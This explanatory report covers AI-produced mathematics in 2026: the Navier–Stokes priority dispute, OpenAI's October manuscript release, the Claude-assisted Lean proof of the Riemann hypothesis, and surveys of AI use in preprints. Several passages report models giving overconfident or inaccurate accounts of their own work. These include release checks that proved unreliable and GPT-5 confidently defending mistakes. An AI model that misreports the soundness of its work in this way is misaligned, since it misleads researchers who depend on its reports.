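About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released related results that he and Alpöge, who was working in a personal capacity, had obtained with several AI models. They used a variant of the same method to prove blow-up with a smooth force for three simpler systems, including the three-dimensional Euler equations, and checked the work in Lean. Buckmaster called one of the three papers "AI slop" and apologized for it. He and Alpöge had planned to spend longer making the proofs readable.

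Buckmaster said that OpenAI had turned to the problem only after hearing about his and Alpöge's progress. Willison (2026) quotes his statement at length in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into OpenAI's Codex for the whole project. He asked OpenAI whether its model had seen those sessions and was told that it did not look up user data. When he asked again about training, he got no answer. He also said that OpenAI offered to let him write a paper on its result, but without Alpöge, who worked for a competitor.

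OpenAI agrees that rumors prompted its work, which began on September 1, but denies seeing anything by Buckmaster and Alpöge before they published. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory," as Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports. But OpenAI said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, according to CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was "not accusing anyone of anything."

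The two proofs use similar methods, but this is weak evidence of copying because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the approach. Outsiders cannot tell what was in the training data. Even the rumor may have helped by suggesting that a famous problem was within reach. OpenAI recognizes Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on the Euler equations and claims priority on Navier–Stokes. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) would allow them a share of any prize, because the institute may reward earlier published insights that a solution depends on. OpenAI has said it will not seek the money.

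The race also gave Lean a new use. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed that mathematicians had begun to use Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before writing a proof that people can follow.

### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which list no human authors and are grouped into 372 families of related results. Its agents had attempted about 4,000 problems. The average solution took as much computing as roughly three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models, according to Hindustan Times (2026).

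OpenAI supplied formal proofs for 127 of the 372 families, or about a third. Liu reports that within days it had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Those seventeen are only 2 percent of the total, but many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and hardly anyone could have read them in that time. Liu's own group later ran its checking program, OSVerify, on 11 of the preprints and found mistakes in every one. This shows that the checks OpenAI's model made before release were not reliable, but not that the 11 theorems are false, since authors can often repair mistakes in long proofs.

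The company published its agents' reasoning for only ten of the problems and did not say which ones the agents had failed to solve. Mathematicians therefore can't tell whether the failures have something in common, such as a field or a style of argument.

The manuscripts include claims that would be milestones if correct. One is about Kakeya sets, which contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. In the plane such a set can have zero area, but mathematicians have long conjectured that it must have the full dimension of the space around it. OpenAI's manuscript claims a proof for four-dimensional space. Another manuscript claims to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

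### Navier–Stokes without a force

On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page proof, written with heavy use of AI, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. In unbounded space, such a solution refutes statement A and also proves C, since zero is a smooth force. The result is therefore stronger than OpenAI's.

According to Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof follows a route that specialists had expected to work. The route is to find a flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. The equations allow this because any solution remains a solution if it is shrunk to half the size, with twice the speed and a quarter of the duration. If the first stage lasts one second, the later ones last 1/4 of a second, 1/16 of a second and so on. Together they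 take 4/3 of a second, and the speed doubles at each stage. The energy stays finite because each stage has twice the speed of the previous one but an eighth of the volume, and so half the energy.

A computer first finds an approximate flow of this kind, and a theorem then guarantees that an exact one lies nearby, provided the approximation is good enough. In the same way, 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is more, so 2 must have a square root between 1.41 and 1.42. The team has written a Lean library of about 600,000 lines, but by late November it had not released the numerical certificate that the proof needs, and nobody outside the team had checked the result.

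With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved unforced blow-up for the Euler equations. That proof is readable and formalized in Lean, and Tao considered it the best understood of the results announced that day.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum is finite when s is a complex number with real part above 1, and a standard method extends the function to every other s except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line in the complex plane.

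The zeros determine how far the primes stray from their average distribution. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, is too high by only 38,263. A zero to the right of the line would eventually cause much larger errors. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for numbers up to x is less than √x log x/(8π) for every x from 2,657 up. For a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million. Schoenfeld's bound and many other theorems that assumed the hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

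Computers had confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the critical line, but no finite check could cover them all. In August, Claude proved that about two-thirds of all the zeros lie on it. In October, OpenAI claimed in a manuscript on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that the real part of every zero is below 1 by at least a fixed amount. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said in the Hindustan Times article *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that this had been "a colossal shock," and that the full proof was several orders of magnitude more shocking. The full hypothesis implies the weaker one, so the full proof also establishes the October claim, whether or not OpenAI's own argument is sound.

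### What Alpöge and Claude contributed

Alpöge, who worked with an internal version of Claude, announced the proof on November 20 in a four-page note. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the note at length. The note's timeline covers about six weeks, from a result in OpenAI's October 6 release to November 16.

The OpenAI result was related to an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had given a new proof of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. The analogue concerns equations in modular arithmetic, where only remainders matter. For example, it implies that for a prime p, the number of solutions to y² = x³ + 1 among the remainders modulo p differs from p by at most 2√p. When p is 7, there are 11 solutions, so the difference is 4, and the limit is about 5.3.

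Stepanov's argument uses a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. For instance, the polynomial (x − 3)² has a zero at 3 that counts twice. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros when repeats count separately, so if every solution counts m times, there are at most d/m solutions. Repeated zeros can be detected with the polynomial's derivative, which is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, which makes the argument hard to carry over to ordinary primes.

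Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute for the repeated zeros. Alpöge had been exploring a simplified "toy setting" in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in number theory. This led them to theta lifts. An automorphic form is a function with an exceptionally large group of symmetries, and a theta lift turns one into an automorphic form for a different group. Their proof applies many theta lifts in a row, each taking the place of one repetition of a zero.

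Claude's best-known contribution was to propose that this chain have √X lifts. The proof estimates the sum up to X of the von Mangoldt function, which Price's AI proof had also used for problem 1196. Apart from logarithmic factors, √X is also the largest error that the Riemann hypothesis allows in this estimate. Alpöge writes that Claude made tens of contributions of this caliber and "far outpaced me near the finish line."

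According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge says in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense." His account is the main evidence for who did what, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But he did not overstate his own role, and it is awkward for a mathematician to admit that he didn't fully understand his own proof.

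### How the Lean community checked the proof in a day

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. No one could read it all, but the proof could be checked without that. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems.

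The first task was to make sure that the theorem was really the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already had a formal statement, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described more than a year before the proof existed. It is only a few lines long:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
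    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition and the definition of the zeta function it uses.

Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's files without errors, and all obtained the same exported proof. The export is a plain record of logical steps, so malicious code in the original files could not affect the later checks. Volunteers also wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. This ruled out a proof of some easier statement with the same name.

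Finally, several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, checked the export. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks. The main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This matters because Lean lets authors add axioms, so a dishonest or careless author could assume the hardest step. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that a few of Sutherland's extra checks were still running on November 22, but the completed ones had found nothing wrong.

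The checks also cover the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions resemble the zeta function but weight its terms in a repeating pattern, as in 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. They describe how the primes divide among remainders, such as 1 and 3 after division by 4. The result does not extend to all the broader families of functions that have similar conjectures.

### Reading the proof

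Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on the full power of modern work in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. He had said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected its proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Alpöge's note suggests that the proof makes such a connection between Stepanov's method and automorphic forms. Nobody can judge how new the connection is until more people have worked through the argument.

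Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has repeated the checks and circulated a draft explanation of the methods. But in early December no journal had yet published a complete, readable account, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify the proof greatly, perhaps very soon.

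The lack of a paper also delays the prize. Clay's rules require publication in a refereed outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Clay's president, Martin Bridson, said the institute had written the rules "in a pre-AI era" and had not decided whether to give Alpöge the money.

The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has meanwhile been writing a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. His draft is about 940 pages long, and he says it has problems and is far from ready.

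### The Millennium problems still open

Four of the seven problems that Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles list in *The Millennium Prize Problems* remain open:

- P versus NP: whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.
- The Hodge conjecture, about which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind.
- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, about how many rational solutions certain cubic equations have.
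- The Yang–Mills problem, about the mathematical basis of particle physics. At least one half of it, the "mass gap," is still open.

### How strong the evidence is

A formal check and an expert reading answer different questions. Lean can establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. A reader can judge what is new in a proof but may miss an error. The autumn's results stood as follows in early December:

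| Result | Formal check | Expert reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unforced Euler blow-up | Yes | Readable proof |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Yes, with a dispute about the statement | Believed correct, but hard to learn from |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes, by many outsiders | Barely begun |
| October release | 127 of 372 families | Little so far, with some errors found |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Incomplete without the numerical certificate | General strategy only |
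| Masullo's manuscript | No | Unfinished draft |

The October manuscripts with neither a formal proof nor an expert reader are the weakest evidence here, however important their titles sound. The withdrawals show that some of the confidence the models expressed was misplaced.

### How much people guided the work

Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work for six weeks, so Claude did not solve the problem autonomously. The proof is evidence of what a very good number theorist can do with an unreleased model, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have found the approach without him. In September OpenAI had set its agents to work on every Millennium problem then open, including the Riemann hypothesis, but announced a solution only to Navier–Stokes.

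People did less during the Navier–Stokes run itself. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and organized the agents, which then worked for 88 hours. But the agents could read stored web pages, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published a method that lacked only a smooth force. Buckmaster and Alpöge, by contrast, spent most of a year on their fluid results, and much of their work was turning AI output into proofs that others could read.

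In the October release, people supplied the problems and the agents did nearly everything else. The formally checked results among the 372 families are therefore better evidence of AI's ability to work independently than the Riemann proof is, although the problems are less famous.

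## How much does AI help mathematicians in their own research?

Most mathematicians use public chatbots and coding agents, not unreleased models or thousands of agents, and they usually work on far less famous problems. By August 2026, about a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI. Nobody has measured how much time this saves, so the evidence comes mainly from mathematicians' own accounts.

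### How many papers acknowledge AI

A preprint is a paper posted online before journal review, in mathematics mostly on a server called arXiv. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, reports for Epoch AI that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August. Six percent of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

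*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* gives similar totals and describes its method in detail. The researchers downloaded all 32,944 papers posted under a mathematics label between March 1 and August 20, 2026. They had GPT-5.6 Terra fill in a questionnaire about each one, and it had to quote the passage that supported every answer. Volunteers are still checking a sample by hand, so there is no published error rate yet. The counts give these shares of each month's papers:

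| Acknowledged use | March | April | May | June | July | August 1–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 4.7% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 14.9% | 24.1% |
| Substantive | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 14.1% |
| Constructing proofs | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 9.9% |

"Substantive" covers help with constructing proofs, formulating problems, formalizing or verifying results, and other research tasks. This broad definition is probably why the August figure is more than twice Epoch AI's 6 percent. Over the whole period, AI was still used most often for language and formatting, in 2,108 papers. Another 1,229 papers acknowledged help with code and computation, and 1,225 with proofs.

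Substantive use of AI varied widely by field. It appeared in 13 percent of papers in metric geometry and 12 percent in combinatorics, but in only about 2 percent in numerical analysis or partial differential equations. AI may be better at the first two fields, or their researchers may be quicker to try it or more willing to admit it.

The papers with substantive AI use also discuss 717 named open problems and, by their authors' account, fully resolve 510 of them. These are not all separate, confirmed discoveries, since the sum-product conjecture, for instance, appears twice and nobody has checked all the claims.

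### What acknowledgements miss

An author can use AI without mentioning it. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, looked at every new paper in two fields, classical analysis and representation theory, during the week of September 14. De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, read the 152 papers' statements himself, without AI:

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
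| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

More than half of the papers therefore contain no statement either way. De Bie wrote to every paper's authors to ask for one. He had received 33 replies by the time he published his results, and several authors promised to add a statement.

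His figure of 35 percent for mathematical use is far above the 14 percent for August. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since with a sample of 152 papers the true share is probably between about 27 and 43 percent. The choice of fields is also unlikely to explain it, since the two fields' rates of substantive use between March and August were only slightly above the average for mathematics. Use may have kept growing, or more authors may have begun to report it.

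Some of the increase since the spring may be an increase in disclosure, because norms for reporting AI use were changing. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026, urges authors to include a section on the tools they used. Springer has told the journal whose board includes De Bie that it will require AI statements by the end of the year.

Software that recognizes AI writing can help measure AI use without relying on authors to report it honestly. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed passages from papers posted before ChatGPT existed and had one of 15 models write a replacement for each from the rest of the paper. They trained detectors to tell the originals from the replacements, then tested one random proof and one random passage of prose from each paper in a large sample. In mathematics papers from August 2026, their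 detector flagged 17.6 percent of the proofs and 23.1 percent of the prose passages.

Hardly any of these are false positives, since the detector flagged fewer than 1 in 10,000 passages from 2018, 2019 and 2021. Both figures are well above what authors acknowledge. In August, authors mentioned AI help with proofs in about 10 percent of papers and with language or formatting in 14 percent. The true share of papers containing AI text is probably higher still, because checking one random proof per paper would usually miss a single AI-written proof among ten.

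But the detector responds to style, not to the origin of an idea. It may flag a proof that a mathematician found and a model wrote up, and it will probably miss one that a model found if a mathematician rewrote it. It also cannot reliably separate text that AI wrote from text that AI polished. When Huang and colleagues tried it on peer reviews written by people and then polished by AI, it flagged between 17 and 42 percent of them.

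Mathematicians still seem more open about AI than other scientists. Only 76 of more than 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 disclosed using AI writing tools, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). Those 76 were about one in 40 of the papers suspected of using them.

### Learning methods from other fields

These counts measure how many people use AI but not how much it helps them. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, mathematicians most often described using it to learn about techniques from areas they didn't know. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it applied to his problem.

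In *Care for a little more AI?*, Hugo Duminil-Copin (2026), a mathematician based in Geneva and near Paris, writes that he finds the models far better than he is at many mathematical tasks. One example is their encyclopedic knowledge of his own and neighboring fields. He adds that he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs. One of De Bie's correspondents said that AI had found a link they had never noticed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers.

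Mathematicians are probably less likely to report AI's help with literature or references than its help with proofs. Only 524 of the papers in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* acknowledge help with literature or references, fewer than half as many as acknowledge help with proofs.

### Improving a known result

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tested whether GPT-5 Pro could strengthen a proven theorem that was probably not the best possible. He and his colleagues included the test in case studies they published in November 2025.

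The theorem is about gradient descent, a standard way to find the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The length of each step is the slope multiplied by a fixed step size, η. For a bowl-shaped function whose slope changes at a rate of at most L, the method is guaranteed to work if η is below 2/L. A recent paper had introduced the question of when the drop in height at each step is never larger than the drop before it. Drops of 3, 5 and 2 would fail this condition because the second is larger than the first.

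The paper's first version proved that a step size η is always safe up to 1/L but not above 1.75/L. A second version extended the safe range to 1.75/L. In August 2025, Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the condition. It produced a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L in 17 and a half minutes.

If Dₖ is the drop at step k and Δₖ is the change in slope during that step, the proof combines standard inequalities to get

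Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (1.5/L − η) |Δₖ|².

The right side cannot be negative when η is at most 1.5/L, so each drop is at least as large as the next. Bubeck checked the proof and found no web search in the model's reasoning log. He estimates that some experts could have found the proof in hours and most would have needed a few days.

GPT-5 Pro got about two-thirds of the way from the old bound to the best one. It missed the clever weighting of inequalities that the human proof uses to reach 1.75/L, though OpenAI's internal models later derived that bound without seeing the paper. Bubeck also knew before he asked that a better result existed, whereas researchers usually don't know this and may spend days trying to improve a bound that can't be improved.

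### Routine but laborious derivations

Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, asked GPT-5 Pro to find the symmetries of an equation that describes unchanging waves around a rotating black hole. These symmetries are transformations that turn any solution of the equation into another solution. The method for finding them is known but takes a lot of work. Lupsasca had recently found three nontrivial ones, in work the model could not access.

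After five minutes, GPT-5 Pro wrongly answered that the equation had no symmetries beyond trivial ones. Lupsasca opened a new session and asked about the same equation in flat space, where there is no black hole. The model found the right symmetries in ten minutes. He then repeated the original question in the same session, and after 18 minutes the model gave all three symmetries correctly.

Lupsasca thinks help like this could cut the time between an idea and a publishable result from months to days. But he recognized the model's first answer as wrong because he already knew the right one, which also helped him choose a good warm-up question. Someone who didn't know the answer might have believed the model and given up.

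Other researchers outline a proof and leave the details to AI. *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes machine learning theorists who give AI tools a high-level sketch and get back a rigorous proof. The researchers supply the strategy, which is often the harder part.

### Searching for a construction

AI's contribution is easiest to see when the task is to find an object that a computer can test. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is built for such tasks. As Liu explains, a model proposes candidates and a program scores them, so the method works best when the goal is to maximize or minimize a number that a computer can calculate. Bubeck and colleagues compare the process to climbing a hill, because each improvement in the score shows which way to go.

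Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, had worked for several weeks on a problem without such a score. It arose while he was writing a new volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* (Knuth, 2026, *Claude’s Cycles*). The problem concerns all the points (i, j, k) whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, each raising a different coordinate by 1, with m − 1 going back to 0. The question is whether all the arrows can be divided into three closed routes that each visit every point exactly once.

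Knuth had solved the case m = 3. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, but they revealed no general rule. Stappers then gave the question to Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote and ran programs for about an hour and recorded 31 "explorations." Simple formulas failed, and a brute-force search was too slow. In the 15th exploration, Claude divided the points into layers according to the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. In the 20th, a random search found a solution for m = 4, but further random searches produced no pattern, and Claude wrote that it needed "pure math." In the 30th, it went back to that solution and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate, which gave a rule for odd m.

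For the first of the three routes, the rule is:

- If s = 0, raise i when j = m − 1, and otherwise raise k.
- If s is between 0 and m − 1, raise k when i = m − 1, and otherwise raise j.
- If s = m − 1, raise k when i = 0, and otherwise raise j.

With m = 3, the route starts 022 → 002 → 000 → 001 → 011 and visits all 27 points before returning to 022.

Stappers tested Claude's program for every odd m up to 101, and Knuth then proved that it works for all odd m. One step of the proof looks at the points on the route where i = 0 and s = 0. Each time the route reaches one of these points, k has increased by 2 since the previous one. Repeatedly adding 2 reaches every remainder modulo m when m is odd, but only half of them when m is even. Kim Morrison of the Lean community had formalized the proof by March 4, 2026, less than a week after Knuth wrote his note. Knuth also worked out that Claude's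 solution is one of exactly 760 with the same simple form.

The session needed a lot of supervision. Claude sometimes stopped because of random errors, and restarting it lost earlier results. Stappers had to remind it every two or three programs to record its progress. When he asked it to continue with even m, it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its programs correctly. Another four hours a few days later brought only partial progress.

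Other people soon solved the even case with other models. Ho Boon Suan in Singapore used GPT-5.3-Codex to find a rule for even m of 8 or more. The newly released GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof of the rule. Ho did not have to edit the proof, and Knuth called it "apparently flawless." Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with both GPT and Claude, found a much simpler rule. By March 6, the problem that had occupied Knuth for weeks was solved for all m above 2.

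### Checking and formalizing proofs

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* counts 427 papers that acknowledge AI's help with formalization or verification. A person can also formalize a proof that AI wrote. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript that an internal version of Claude had produced under his direction. It answers a 1947 question of Heinz Hopf by showing that the six-dimensional sphere admits a complex structure, so complex numbers can serve as consistent local coordinates everywhere on it. Liu reports that B. Alexeev then formalized the proof in Lean.

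AI is less dependable at checking proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Liu's group asked Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to review a number theory proof about the Manin constant, and the models found no error in 12 rounds of review. The group's own system, OSVerify, found one and suggested a fix, although it ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In OSVerify, one agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real, which keeps real errors from being lost among false alarms.

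If a strong model checks a proof and reports no errors, that gives a mathematician some reassurance, but not much. Pavel Etingof of MIT advises students to follow the mathematics in anything they discuss with AI and to check whatever they use. He warns that AI can be "both very productive and very counterproductive" (Etingof, 2026).

### Models alone and in a harness

OSVerify is a harness, like those in the First Proof rounds. Liu's group has also built three harnesses that look for proofs. Rethlas alternates between writing a proof and checking it. Danus runs a team of agents that share a growing network of verified facts, and Pharos is a redesign of Danus for stronger models. Liu compares them with models working alone:

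| Problem | Model alone | Model in a harness |
|---|---|---|
| Cocharacters, in the theory of algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: correct proof in 44 minutes |
| Polynomials attached to matroids | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 5 hours |
| Tangent classes of matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro: no solution | Danus with GPT-5.5: solved in about 5 days |
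| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, already a theorem | GPT-6 Astra with expert guidance: no solution | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra: proof in 20 hours |

(A matroid is an abstract version of the notion of independence in algebra and geometry.)

The harness did better than the model working alone in every comparison, even when the harness used a weaker version of the model. But Liu helped build these systems, says the notes are biased, and presents the comparisons as selected results. The comparisons also don't show whether the models alone would have done as well with the same time and computing, and success over several days may come partly from making more attempts.

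In First Proof, whose organizers counted every failure, ProofCouncil solved more problems than OpenAI's model alone, but other harnesses matched the model or did worse. A good harness can evidently help with some problems, but it's hard to tell from Liu's table how often.

### Why the accounts are weaker evidence than tests

Survivorship bias affects these accounts, as it does announcements of solved problems. Bubeck's experiment is a partial exception, since he says that it was his first of this type and that he tried no other paper. Company ties are also a concern, because half the people who wrote the GPT-5 case studies work for OpenAI. Knuth had no such tie and was somewhat skeptical at first, so his account is more persuasive in this respect.

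None of the accounts compares similar mathematicians working on similar problems with and without AI, so none can properly measure the time saved. Bubeck's "hours" or "a few days" is his guess about how long other experts would have needed. Comparing Knuth's several weeks with Claude's one hour is closer to a real test, but that hour doesn't include Stappers's supervision, Knuth's proof or any of the work on even m. Single cases also can't show how often AI makes mistakes. Bubeck and colleagues warn that GPT-5 can make mistakes confidently and defend them, and that results may depend on small details of the prompt, so repeating the same task might give a different result.

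The accounts record kinds of help that test scores don't show. GPT-5 Pro would have earned no points for 1.5/L on a final-answer question asking for the largest safe step size, but a mathematician who had only the 1/L bound would have welcomed the improvement. Claude would have failed a test that asked for all m, even though its rule for odd m settled half the problem and prompted other people to finish it. A score also wouldn't have shown that Lupsasca could rescue a failed calculation by asking one easier question, or that Stappers had to keep reminding Claude to save its work.

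## What does research require beyond solving stated problems?

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published an open letter criticizing AI companies for racing to solve famous mathematical problems. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that mathematicians solve problems mainly to understand mathematics better, and that a proof nobody understands does little to help. Others, including the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, think solving problems can be a goal in itself. There is strong evidence that AI can solve problems, but far less evidence on whether it can choose good questions or build theories.

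### Understanding as the goal

William Thurston, a Fields medalist, argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that understanding matters more than theorems. Early in his career he had quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began leaving the subject and warning students away from it, because they thought he would soon leave nothing to prove. He thought that plenty of good questions remained, but that his papers had given readers the results without the way of thinking behind them. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he spent more time explaining how he thought, and many others proved results with his methods.

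In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis quotes a shorter statement by Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis, who left academia to found a machine-learning startup, considers his best theorem to be one he never wrote down. The proof came to him just before a conference talk, and he had time only to add an informal remark to his last slide. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls human understanding the product of mathematical work and describes theorems and proofs as its "residue".

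Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example from childhood of what people learn from a problem they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that two positive cubes never add up to another cube. He started with the differences between consecutive cubes, hoping to see why none of them was a cube, and then took the differences of those differences:

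| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 1, 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 6, 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6, 6 |

He found by experiment that taking repeated differences of nth powers always leads to a constant row of n!, which is 6 for cubes and 24 for fourth powers. This got him no closer to Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand difference sequences much better when a teacher later covered them. A ready-made proof of the theorem would not have taught him this.

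Daniel Litt, the University of Toronto mathematician who found the unit distance disproof exciting, also distinguishes solving problems from the rest of research. *Working with LLMs to do high quality math* (Litt, 2026) says that "our goal is not to produce papers, but rather to do high quality mathematics." The introduction to an interview with him, *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), summarizes his view that models can work through calculations, combine known techniques and search enormous spaces, but struggle with intuition, building theory and identifying the right questions.

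### What the Fields medalists asked for

The letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics," appeared three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Digi24 published the text in Romanian in *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*. The medalists compare famous problems to landmarks and lighthouses. In the past, solving one was a clear sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent a long time studying and simplifying. The medalists argue that AI companies treat the same problems as benchmarks, and that this harms mathematics. In a sentence Gowers quotes, they warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas."

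Much of the concern is about students. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that the medalists described problems as a way for students to develop their skills, which takes time and contact with other people. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the letter, compared AI solutions to an airdrop on the summit of Mount Everest, which is very different from climbing it.

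The medalists made a broad request of the companies, writing that mathematicians, AI developers and society as a whole must address these issues "urgently." Tao (2026) invited others to sign the letter, and more than 7,200 had done so by September 16.

In the Straits Times article, OpenAI denies a different complaint, that it had access to Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. The company did seek outside advice that autumn. Twyman reports in *The Bull Case for AI* that OpenAI created an independent panel to review more than 100 unreleased solutions and prepare them for publication. Its members included Gowers, Martin Hairer, the physicist Edward Witten and the mathematician Ravi Vakil. Prospect's *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’* describes what may be the same body, an Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence formed after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and says that Tao became involved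 with it. OpenAI kept producing proofs in bulk, and released its 722 manuscripts on October 6, less than four weeks after the letter.

Tao's signature was notable because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by September Tao was calling the video "that infamous advertisement." He thought companies had become too focused on racing to build powerful autonomous AI, regardless of its value to society. In the same week, a group of mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun planning before the Navier–Stokes news.

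### Tao's "Math 2.0"

Tao developed his own version of the argument in a public lecture at Caltech on October 9. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) calls the past an era of "proof scarcity." Proofs were rare and usually took great expertise, so the number of problems solved was a fairly accurate proxy for progress. Universities and journals based their rewards on that number.

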